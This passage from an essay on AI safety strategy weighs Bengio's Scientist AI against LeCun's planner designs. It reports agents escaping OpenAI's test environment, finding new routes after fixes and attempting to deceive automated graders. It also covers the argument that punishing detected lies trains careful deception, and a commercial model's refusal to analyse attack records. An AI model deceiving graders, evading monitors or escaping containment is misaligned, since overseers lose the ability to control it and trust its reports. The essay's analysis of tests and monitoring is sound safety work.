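The attack also showed a drawback of restricting access. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercial language model, the model refused to help. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* reports that an open model eventually did the analysis.

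The most likely danger doesn't always deserve the most effort. Bengio thinks a deliberate seizure of power is more likely than an accident, but he told Wiblin that he spends nearly all his time outside policy work on Scientist AI. This makes sense if he can do more about accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one danger has a 10% chance of happening and research could cut that chance by a twentieth, while another has a 5% chance and research could cut it by half. Research would then lower the first danger's probability by 0.5 percentage points and the second's by 2.5.

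Better incident records would help settle which failure matters most. In a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute and cited by Digi24, user reports of AI deception rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Some of that rise is probably because more people use agents and know what to look for, and comparing deception with misuse would require similar figures for misuse. A useful register would record whether each serious incident began with a goal the model had learned, an objective someone had written badly, or a person who meant harm. If people who meant harm caused most of the damage, using models that otherwise behaved well, some of the money now spent on training and writing objectives should go to access control.

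### Whether engineers get a second chance

LeCun's comparison with the turbojet depends on engineers finding and fixing faults before they do too much damage, and he expects there to be time for this. According to Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs*, he told Axios that human-level AI isn't coming soon and that company bosses have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He dismisses the idea that a small team could get there in secret, because he thinks a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community.

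If LeCun is right, powerful AI will arrive slowly and in public, and its early faults will appear while the machines are still weak. But the July attack is a problem for this argument, even if human-level AI is decades away, because machines can evidently do serious damage well before they match people at everything. LeCun also told Axios that today's tools are still not very good at reasoning, yet the agents found software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and kept a complicated operation going for days.

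Bengio says that nobody can guarantee that the companies' current methods will work or that they will fail, and that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him. A small risk can also add up. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 generations would be about 18%. If engineers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, it would be only about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the total risk depends on whether fixing the faults people can see also reduces the risk from the ones they can't.

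The record from July is mixed. OpenAI closed the known routes out of its test environment on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another. That is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to fix problems one at a time. However, the companies eventually contained the attack, and OpenAI has published a plan to strengthen its security, monitoring and training. LeCun expects failures of this kind, which people survive and learn from. But this one provides little evidence about whether people could survive and learn from the failure of a more capable system.

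Repairs can also hide a fault without removing it. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying has the same effect on a learning system as a penalty for getting caught. Training punishes only detected lies, so a model may learn to lie more carefully. The essay is mainly about future AI that learns in a brain-like way, but it applies the argument equally to language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's findings fit the argument only partly, because its agents tried to deceive the automated graders but showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers.

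OpenAI itself has become less confident. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents in September 2026. OpenAI also said it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

An outside team could test whether ordinary engineering is working by checking each repair on cases the developers hadn't used to make it, and by looking for signs that the model had detected the test. Repairs that held up over several generations of models would favour LeCun's approach of improving cost functions and constraints as the machines develop. If each new model passed the old tests but failed new ones, spending the money on a different way of training would make more sense.

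### What anyone will build in time

Critics complain that even if Scientist AI's design is sound, it will be of little use if it arrives after the systems it was supposed to replace. They raise this concern because LawZero is so much smaller than its rivals. In July 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) put LawZero's staff at about 40. Its executive director hoped to reach 100 within a year and more than 300 eventually.

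Bengio replies that his method uses the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data as current models, so he doesn't expect it to take a decade. He also thinks it could produce more capable systems, because it trains them to find good explanations. Wiblin was sceptical, since the companies would presumably be investing heavily in it if that were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. The mathematics has been public since the summer, so his first reason will become less convincing if no company takes up the idea.

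Wiblin suggested that a company that had fallen behind might be more willing to take the gamble because it had less to lose, and Bengio found this plausible. LawZero's managers plan to start with the guardrail for existing models, perhaps working with firms such as Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and might later offer a complete model of their own.

LeCun's machine suits the market better in one respect, because it is an agent and customers want agents. AMI Labs has raised nearly thirty times as much money as LawZero. But LeCun still needs conceptual breakthroughs, and he told Manyika that a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry. The published V-JEPA 2 planner could move cups around a table, while language-model agents already do a great deal of paid work.

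The objection about timing applies to both men, and how serious it is depends on who is right about the pace of progress. If LeCun is right, there may be time to finish both designs. If progress is as fast as the leading companies expect, probably neither will be ready, and safety for the next few years will depend on checks around existing agents and control over who can use them. The schedule isn't completely fixed, since OpenAI paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of Astra after the July attack.

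A fair test of LawZero's first product would be to train a small Predictor and an ordinary language model of the same size on the same raw data, then use both to monitor records of agents like those in July. The Predictor would have to beat a decent competitor, since OpenAI found that its existing review model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That was easier than live monitoring, because OpenAI already knew those runs had gone wrong and the agents weren't trying to get past that reviewer. If the Predictor caught clearly more of the harmful actions without raising more false alarms, there would be a good case for paying for a larger one. If the ordinary model did just as well, spending the money on improving the monitors companies already have would do more good sooner.

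LeCun's supporters could run a similar comparison by giving a planner with guardrail objectives and a language-model agent the same long job on a computer, with a tempting shortcut that amounts to cheating. If the planner finished the job without taking the shortcut, even when its designers hadn't anticipated it, companies would have a practical reason to fund LeCun's design.
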